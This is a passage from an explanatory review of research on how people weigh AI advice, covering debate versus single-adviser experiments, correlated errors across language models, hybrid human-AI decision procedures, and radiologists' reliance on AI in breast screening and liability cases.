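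When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate made no difference to how often judges were right (78%, against 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it did so (87%) than when it argued for right ones (74%). An opponent could therefore point out few flaws that judges had not already noticed.

The size of the human result is uncertain. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancies only in June, and the participants changed over those months, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in more than format. Six of the 19 participants were also on the research team.

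Khan and colleagues found a gap of the same size with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again with a text judges could not read. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates.

The mistakes in both studies suggest why an opponent helped. Michael and colleagues examined wrong verdicts from consultancies and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that this was by far the most common error in their consultancies too. An opponent has a strong reason to present that evidence. When judges went wrong in debates, it was often because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations or missed good ones. The new evidence probably did more than the conflict itself to protect people from faulty advice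 in these experiments, and a second verdict given on its own contains no such evidence.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people who consult an AI have at least a hunch about the answer, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both for three rounds, citing reference sources, and participants could ask questions.

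Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy barely changed it (61% before and 60% after). Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points among people with mainstream beliefs, but only 5 points and not significant among skeptics.

The published counts also allow a split by whether the consultant was right, as in the table.

| Advisers | Accuracy with a wrong adviser alone | Accuracy with a right adviser alone | Accuracy with both sides |
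| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 60% | about 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 87% | 74% | 78% |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 84% | 70% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, a correct opposing case added 33 points and a wrong one subtracted 14. The same trade-off appears in how people revised their first answers. Participants with mainstream beliefs who were right at first kept their answer 40% of the time when a lone consultant argued against it and 87% after a debate. Those who were wrong at first switched 78% of the time when a lone consultant corrected them and 43% after a debate. In the terms used for AI advice, debate raised RSR by 47 points and lowered RAIR by 34. Tsuchiya and Baba's split panels produced the same kind of trade-off.

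Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate, because the consultant is wrong half the time and few people would consult such an AI. With GPT-4o, people were 84% accurate when a lone adviser was right and 37% accurate when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right on 75% of claims, their accuracy would be 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 37, or about 72%, slightly better than the 70% they reached in debates. A lone adviser would match debate if it was right about 70% of the time. With the human experts, it would have to be right about 86% of the time, because hearing a wrong case beside a right one reduced those judges' accuracy so little. These estimates are rough, because people would probably trust a more accurate adviser more, which would change their accuracy both when it was right and when it was wrong.

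*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which had no hidden evidence. The researchers asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well, such as mirror life. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

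Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a significant change, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise is weaker support than it looks, because accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if every judge had flipped a coin after the debate. The groups were also small, about 92 and 80 people judging from the percentages, so the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily have arisen by chance.

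Some of these judges could tell the arguments apart, and confident judgments were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled this group with others who had read a debate before discussing it with each other. Of the pooled judgments, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those in which people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Discussion with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after.

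### Why the early experiments found nothing

Two earlier experiments had suggested that people gain nothing from reading both sides. For the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid professional writers to argue, in up to 500 characters and with supporting quotations, for a right or wrong answer to a question about a story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

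*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of rebuttals because the writers had not previously responded to each other's arguments. The researchers also picked the 16 best judges from a pilot study and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Those who also read the arguments answered 72.8% correctly, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. None of these differences was significant.

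These null results contradict the later gains less directly than the titles suggest, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared two opposing arguments with no argument. They had no group that read only the wrong argument, so they could not tell whether adding a correct one would have reduced its harm. The later experiments tested that, and a method can undo much of the harm of one-sided advice without being better than no advice.

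The judge's access to the text is probably the next most important difference. Judges who could skim the story already had the best evidence, and 75% of them were right without any arguments. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges started at close to 50% confidence in either answer, so the debaters had far more to add. The case for debate is weaker when the judge and the debaters have the same information. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, although the judges in that work were language models.

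Verified quotations also matter, because a judge who can't read the story can still rely on the software's guarantee that a highlighted passage is in it. In the single-turn experiment, the quotations seem to have been the useful part of the material. GPT-4's weakness as a debater is consistent with this, since it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

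The evidence is mixed on whether a longer exchange helps people tell which recommendation is right. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in the human debates came from judges who had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. But adding a round of rebuttal did not help the judges who had access to the story. A longer exchange may help only when each round brings out new evidence.

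More skilled debaters could make judges more or less accurate, because they also argue better for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues argue that skill helps judges find the truth when both sides have it. When human experts replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. If that pattern holds, a correct opposing case becomes more valuable as AIs become more persuasive. But GPT-4 and the human experts differed in many ways besides skill, and no experiment with human judges has varied these four factors one at a time.

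### Both cases from one AI

One AI can argue both sides of a question, so the opposing case doesn't have to come from a second AI. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, who checked claims that others had based on Wikipedia articles and written to be hard to judge. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Another saw ChatGPT's best case that the claim was true next to its best case that it was false, with no verdict. A third read passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, and a fourth had no help. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, and the table separates the claims it judged correctly from those it got wrong.

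| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's case for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |

Showing both cases significantly raised accuracy, by 21 percentage points, where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and significantly lowered it, by 14 points, where the verdict was right. If an AI is right on 78 of 100 claims, people would give about 5 more right answers on the claims it gets wrong and 11 fewer on the rest. Showing both cases would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

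The odds that people chose ChatGPT's answer fell to about 0.4 of their former level, whether the answer was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues' data gave the same figure for some one-word verdicts from peers people didn't know, so reasons from the same AI did no better than those verdicts. However, each group had only 16 people, and those who saw both sides differed in two ways: they were shown an opposing case, and they were no longer shown the verdict.

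The participants' comments help explain the result. In 42% of their explanations, they said they had compared how convincing the two sides were, and in 27% they said they had noticed that both sides pointed to the same answer. Readers could spot some bad arguments from the text alone. For example, ChatGPT's argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that the planet has 14. But its argument for the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers simply stated that he ranks third, while the opposing argument ranked him fifth. Readers couldn't tell from either text which number was right, though a Wikipedia passage could have shown them.

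People who read the passages judged claims about as accurately as those who read the two-sided arguments when ChatGPT was wrong, and somewhat more accurately when it was right, though neither difference was significant. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for ChatGPT's one-sided explanation. An organization that wants people to catch errors may do better to show them the source than a second argument.

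Two-sided arguments did better in a later experiment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked each of 192 people four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, questioned a chatbot and answered again. Half of them read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it. All participants knew that the chatbot was usually right. When asked directly, it was right on three of each person's four questions.

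People who had read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement over their first answers was not significantly larger. They were significantly more accurate on questions where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss where it was right, as one would want from a selective remedy. But this analysis was exploratory, and each person had only one question where the direct answer was wrong.

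Even so, people found the right answer to only 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against an AI whose false claims are consistent with each other.

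### More to gain from the same evidence

The two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues also provides a small test of higher stakes. Judges could abstain, and partway through the study the researchers changed the scoring so that answering was worthwhile only for a judge who was at least 75% sure, up from 60%.

Judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals then abstained on 22% of questions instead of 7%. Their wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% of all questions, and their right answers fell by almost the same amount, from 72.2% to 64.7%. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer did not change significantly.

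In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and money. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions from the same four fields. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The researchers paid the first wave of participants a flat $17.50 per question and offered the second wave another $15 for each right answer.

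People without the list were 74% accurate in both waves. Those with it were 72% accurate in the first wave and 75% in the second. So after 20 minutes of research per question, and with nearly twice as much pay at stake, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Research also made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. The waves had slightly different instructions and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of the bonus. But the result is a reason not to assume that motivated people with time and a search engine will find an AI's errors.

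### When the alternative is wrong too

In all these debates the question had two possible answers, so an opponent who contradicted a wrong adviser had to be right. Many real questions have more than two. In the exercise-recommendation experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI was right 71% of the time.

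For some participants, the AI compared its suggestion with an exercise that "many people" would choose. A model trained on earlier participants' answers picked that exercise. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it suggest the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and used the next most likely wrong exercise as the alternative. Participants therefore saw two wrong options, and the one the AI did not recommend was usually less tempting.

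Overreliance was 58% with or without this alternative. In another group, the alternative was chosen at random from the other six exercises, so it should have been right in about one in six cases where the AI was wrong. Overreliance in that group was 54%, which was not significantly lower.

In Asch's experiments, even a dissenter who gave a wrong answer helped students resist the majority, but the students could see the lines for themselves. People choosing an exercise could not see which one was best, and without AI help they picked it only about 30% of the time. A second recommendation was useful to them only if it was right, and five of the six alternatives to a wrong exercise are also wrong.

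## Whether the second recommendation is right when the AI is wrong

Researchers who run debates know the right answers, so they can pair every faulty argument with a correct one. In ordinary use, nobody knows which recommendations are faulty, so an organization can only add a second source to every case or to cases that someone picks without knowing the answer, as the crowd workers did when they requested second opinions. The second source will sometimes correct the AI, but it will also contradict the AI when it is right and repeat some of its errors.

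### Two sources that are each right on 75 of 100 cases

Suppose an AI and a second source each answer 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. If their errors are independent, the second source is expected to be right on 75% of the AI's 25 errors, or 18.75 cases, and to repeat the other 6.25. If both tend to err on the same cases, the second source might be right on only 10 of the AI's 25 errors and repeat the other 15.

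| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 56.25 | 65 |
| Only the second source right | 18.75 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 18.75 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 6.25 | 15 |
| Total disagreements | 37.5 | 20 |

Either way, the AI is wrong in exactly half of the disagreements. This is true of any two equally accurate sources answering yes-or-no questions. Both make the same number of errors, so after subtracting the errors they share, each has the same number left. These remaining errors are the cases where the sources disagree, because on a yes-or-no question two sources disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong.

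A conflict is still a useful warning, because it raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 25% to 50%, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Flipping a coin at every disagreement would get 75 cases right, the same as always following the AI. A person who could pick the right side 70% of the time would get 82.5 right if the errors were independent and 79 if they overlapped.

Agreement between the two sources is also weaker evidence that they are right when their errors overlap. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time if their errors are independent (56.25 of 62.5 cases), but only 81% if the errors overlap (65 of 80). The person can't tell from the screen that the errors overlap.

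If the second source is less accurate than the AI, the AI is right in most of their disagreements. With a 90% accurate AI, a 75% accurate second source and independent errors, the AI is right in an average of 22.5 of 30 disagreements per 100 cases. If the second source instead repeats 6 of the AI's 10 errors, the AI is right in 19 of 23.

If people reacted as they did in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiment, a bare second verdict would achieve little here. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, a correct peer made people 24 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong AI, and an incorrect peer made them 20 points less likely to follow a right one. With independent errors, each change applies to 18.75 of every 100 cases, so people would gain 4.5 right answers and lose 3.75. With overlapping errors, they would gain 2.4 and lose 2. Either way, the net gain is less than one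 right answer per 100 cases, before counting any change in how people respond when the sources agree.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The overlap can be worked out from each source's error rate and the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For two equally accurate sources, it simplifies to:

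Share of the AI's errors that the second source repeats = error rate + correlation × (1 − error rate)

In the example with 15 shared errors, the correlation is about 0.47, and real language models come close to that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 0.38 on a harder set of exam questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged how one sentence relates to another.

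If the correlation between two AIs' errors is 0.46, the second would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors if both were 75% accurate, and 51% if both were 90% accurate. So at either accuracy, adding an equally accurate language model to catch errors would pair a faulty recommendation with a correct one less than half the time. Better models make fewer errors, but at the same correlation they would still share at least 46% of them.

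Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli calculates that the nine models carried only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, though that was only 17 problems.

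Two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer, even when a question has several. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

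The overlap was larger still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

It is also hard to tell which model is right when they disagree. Chen tried four automatic methods for choosing a model for each question, and none did clearly better than always using the best one. In one method, GPT-5-mini received the question and a summary of each model's strengths, and it chose the model with the best overall record every time. People may have information about a case that these methods lacked, but the disagreement itself evidently gives little indication of which model is right.

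Taking the second recommendation from a different developer's model may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity rather than from their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the verdicts, shared errors were slightly more common across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Shared errors depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so choosing a less similar model may not reduce them if it is also less accurate.

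An organization can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made an error, and if another model also accepts both, the two share that error. But the check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

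A person may be a better second source than another AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. These correlations are also based on how far off each forecast was, so they can't go into the formula for yes-or-no errors.

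### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

People with useful knowledge of their own can still combine it badly with an AI's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability that each condition was present. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

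The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The AI's estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

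To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how radiologists combine the two sources:

Final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

For a radiologist who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The researchers call this automation neglect.

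In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of what they had seen themselves, even though both came from the same X-ray. This error is called signal dependence neglect. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the chance at 50%. The AI's estimate is 40%. On its own, that is strong evidence for the condition, because it is four times the usual rate. But if the AI's estimate already reflects the same shadow, it may be a reason to go below 50%. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence goes above 50% instead.

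The researchers estimate that assuming independence would move radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and the AI's help made them less accurate in those readings. Underweighting the AI can't explain that, because in the model it only makes people benefit less from good evidence.

People who see two AI recommendations could easily make the same mistake, since the models have often learned from similar data. In the earlier example, someone who treats the models' agreement as independent confirmation would be 90% sure when 81% was justified. This experiment had only one AI, so it doesn't test that directly, but the mistake would help explain why participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study gave way so readily to unanimous panels.

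Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's estimate and the cost of a radiologist's time. For the condition they examined most closely, the best policy left about half of the cases to the AI alone, even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, and sent most of the rest to a radiologist who did not see the AI's estimate. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the best division of cases would probably be different today. But the double counting could occur with any AI that reads the same image as the radiologist.

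### Keeping the judgments separate

The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this problem by not showing the AI's answer to the people who judge the case. A person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy for yes-or-no questions. If all errors are independent, H is each person's accuracy and A is the AI's:

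Accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If all three are right 75% of the time, the tree is right 84.4% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three people. If the first person instead repeats 15 of the AI's 25 errors in every 100 cases, the tree is right 80% of the time, provided the tiebreaker is still right on 75% of the disputed cases. Disputed cases are usually harder than average, so even 80% may be optimistic.

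Berger and colleagues simulated the tree with existing human and machine judgments from six datasets, which included skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. The tree was 2 to 10 points more accurate than a vote of three people, but less accurate than the machine alone in all six. In five of the six, people's judgments resembled each other's more than the machine's, so replacing one voter with a machine made the votes more independent.

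### The tree against ordinary AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with ordinary advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and decides. It uses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

The tree was more accurate overall than people with advice because it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate. The table shows what happened when the first person's own judgment differed from the AI's. On average, 100 cases included about 21 such disagreements where the AI was right and 13 where it was wrong.

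| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right answers in 34 disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A second person who has not seen it | 71% | 47% | 21 |
| Nobody (the AI's answer stands) | 100% | 0% | 21 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not those were right. The tiebreakers had no answer of their own to defend, and they sided with the AI much more often. This helped more often than it hurt, but when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker backed the first person only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI seem to mislead people too, so getting the second recommendation from a person doesn't guarantee that it will be correct.

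By these rough averages, always accepting the AI's answer would have settled at least as many disagreements correctly as the tiebreakers did. This fits the earlier finding that the tree did not beat the machine alone, although it did in some of the ten datasets here.

### Telling good advice from bad, or just taking more of it

*Beyond AI advice* measures how well people tell right advice from wrong separately from how much advice they accept. It uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The hit rate is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it and it is right, which is the same as RAIR. The false alarm rate is how often they switch when it is wrong, or 1 − RSR. Two measures follow:

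- Discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell right advice from wrong at all. A positive c means they lean toward rejecting advice, and a negative c means they lean toward accepting it.

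For people with advice, the averages in the table give a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, so the same formulas give a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. The tiebreakers were hardly better than people with advice at telling when the AI was right, and most of the tree's advantage came from accepting more of the AI's answers.

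The hotel-review dataset supports this reading. The AI was right on 87% of the reviews and unaided people on 51%, which is little better than chance, so people couldn't help much as tiebreakers. The tree beat ordinary advice by 6.6 points, but people who saw the AI's verdict along with its accuracy beat the tree by 6 points. They probably did better because they followed the AI more often, since few of them could spot a fake review themselves.

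The model correctly predicted which method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. According to the model, ordinary advice should be the more accurate method mainly when people are good at telling right advice from wrong, or when the AI is much more accurate than they are and they accept most of its recommendations.

The tree increases acceptance of the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Compared with ordinary advice, in 100 cases it gains about 8 right answers when the AI is right and loses about 2.7 when the AI is wrong. Ordinary advice is therefore safer for decisions where accepting a wrong answer from the AI does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A second recommendation shown on screen instead makes people reject more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

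### What the tree costs in labor

With ordinary advice, one person judges each case. The tree adds a second person when the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 20% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets. A clinic with 1,000 scans would therefore need 1,200 to 1,490 readings. Where two people already read every case, as European guidelines recommend for mammograms, the tree could save labor. In the six datasets that Berger and colleagues used, it required 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a vote of three people.

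The tree's accuracy depends on who breaks the tie. In five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, *Beyond AI advice* sorts the people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree was 6 to 17 points more accurate than the first person with AI advice, and the weakest first judges gained the most. With one from the bottom third, it was 1 to 3 points less accurate. An organization with a few excellent judges would do best to save them for disputed cases.

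Both comparisons reuse judgments that people made without knowing that anyone disagreed. In a clinic, a tiebreaker who saw only disputed cases would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed on each one, and might judge it differently. Mixing in undisputed cases would hide which ones were disputed, but each added case would mean more work.

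## Whether the findings hold in real work

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople who had a small bonus at stake, made decisions about invented patients or customers, and used an AI that was wrong in a quarter to half of cases. A radiologist at work has years of training, a patient who may die of a missed cancer, and an AI that is wrong far less often. Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on whether these differences matter, because researchers have studied it both in simulations and in live programs.

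### Radiologists given altered advice

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested six breast radiologists. Each read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with an AI's rating, and then with the rating and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The ratings resembled BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly moved the AI's rating by one category on 60 of the mammograms.

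Radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it appeared before their own reading, and gave up a correct reading for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it appeared afterward.

The study was a simulation, so the radiologists' answers did not affect any patient's care. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers warn against treating the rates as an estimate of what happens in screening. The study therefore tests whether expertise prevents overreliance, but not whether the risk of real harm does.

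The two rates measure different things. The 36.1% includes errors that the radiologists might have made without the AI, while the 33.9% is the share of readings in which they gave up a correct answer, apparently out of all the altered cases, including those they had already misread. Working alone, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the unaltered cases. If they were right as often on their 180 first readings of altered cases, they gave up 61 of about 155 correct readings and kept the rest, for an RSR of about 61%. Tsuchiya and Baba's lay participants had RSRs of 49% to 73% with a single AI, so the radiologists were not obviously better at keeping a correct answer.

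When the AI's rating came first, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered ratings and the most experienced followed 30.0%, although each group had only two people. The heatmaps appeared to help more than experience did, cutting both rates to about 17%. But the heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

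A shift of one category can also matter little or a lot to the patient. Moving a mammogram from "negative" to "benign" changes nothing, whereas moving it from "probably benign" to "suspicious" usually leads to a biopsy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in patient management directly, with 20 radiology residents and 15 synthetic cases. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had categorized correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate from the AI.

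Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in an earlier experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience evidently reduces overreliance but falls far short of eliminating it.

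### When only the AI flags a mammogram

Radiologists in live screening seem to make the opposite mistake and rely too little on AI. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the screening of 54,991 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram independently. Any mammogram that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. This is close to the remedy of showing a second recommendation, but with trained professionals and real patients.

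| Flagged by | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

When only the AI flagged a mammogram, the flag was dismissed in discussion more than 95% of the time. Women flagged by a single radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled, even though they turned out to have cancer much less often. Flags from two radiologists also led to more recalls than flags from one radiologist and the AI, but to the detection of 9 cancers rather than 61.

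If the discussion had applied the same standard to both sources, one might expect women recalled on either kind of flag to have similar chances of cancer. The gap between 22% and 3.4% suggests that the AI's flags had to meet a stricter standard. It doesn't prove this, because a few of the AI's flags may have been convincing on inspection and many baseless. A fair panel would then recall few of these women and usually be right about them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a similar caveat from the researchers, that the AI may have flagged signs less obvious to a radiologist.

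Only the AI flagged 1,800 of the women whom the radiologists did not recall after discussion. The most important missing number is how many of these women later developed cancer, which nobody had yet counted. If very few did, the radiologists were right to be skeptical. The 22% rate can't be applied to this group, because the radiologists presumably recalled the most suspicious cases.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German program in which radiologists accepted more of the AI's warnings. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the "safety net" appeared. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

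The German alerts were also more reliable. About 9% of those shown led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1% of the flags raised only by the Swedish AI. The higher German acceptance rate may therefore reflect better advice rather than more trusting radiologists. In both programs, most warnings raised only by the AI did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists had more chances to learn to doubt them than participants in a short experiment usually get.

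Readers may also be more critical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI gave the first opinion (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

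### Liability for disagreeing with an AI

An accuracy bonus pays the same whether a person reached the right answer by following the AI or by rejecting its advice. But in a liability case, a jury can hold the AI's answer against the person who rejected it.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The information about the AI varied between participants.

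| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors judged it most harshly when the AI had been right. Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher, thinks people regard AI as almost infallible, which would explain why learning the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient.

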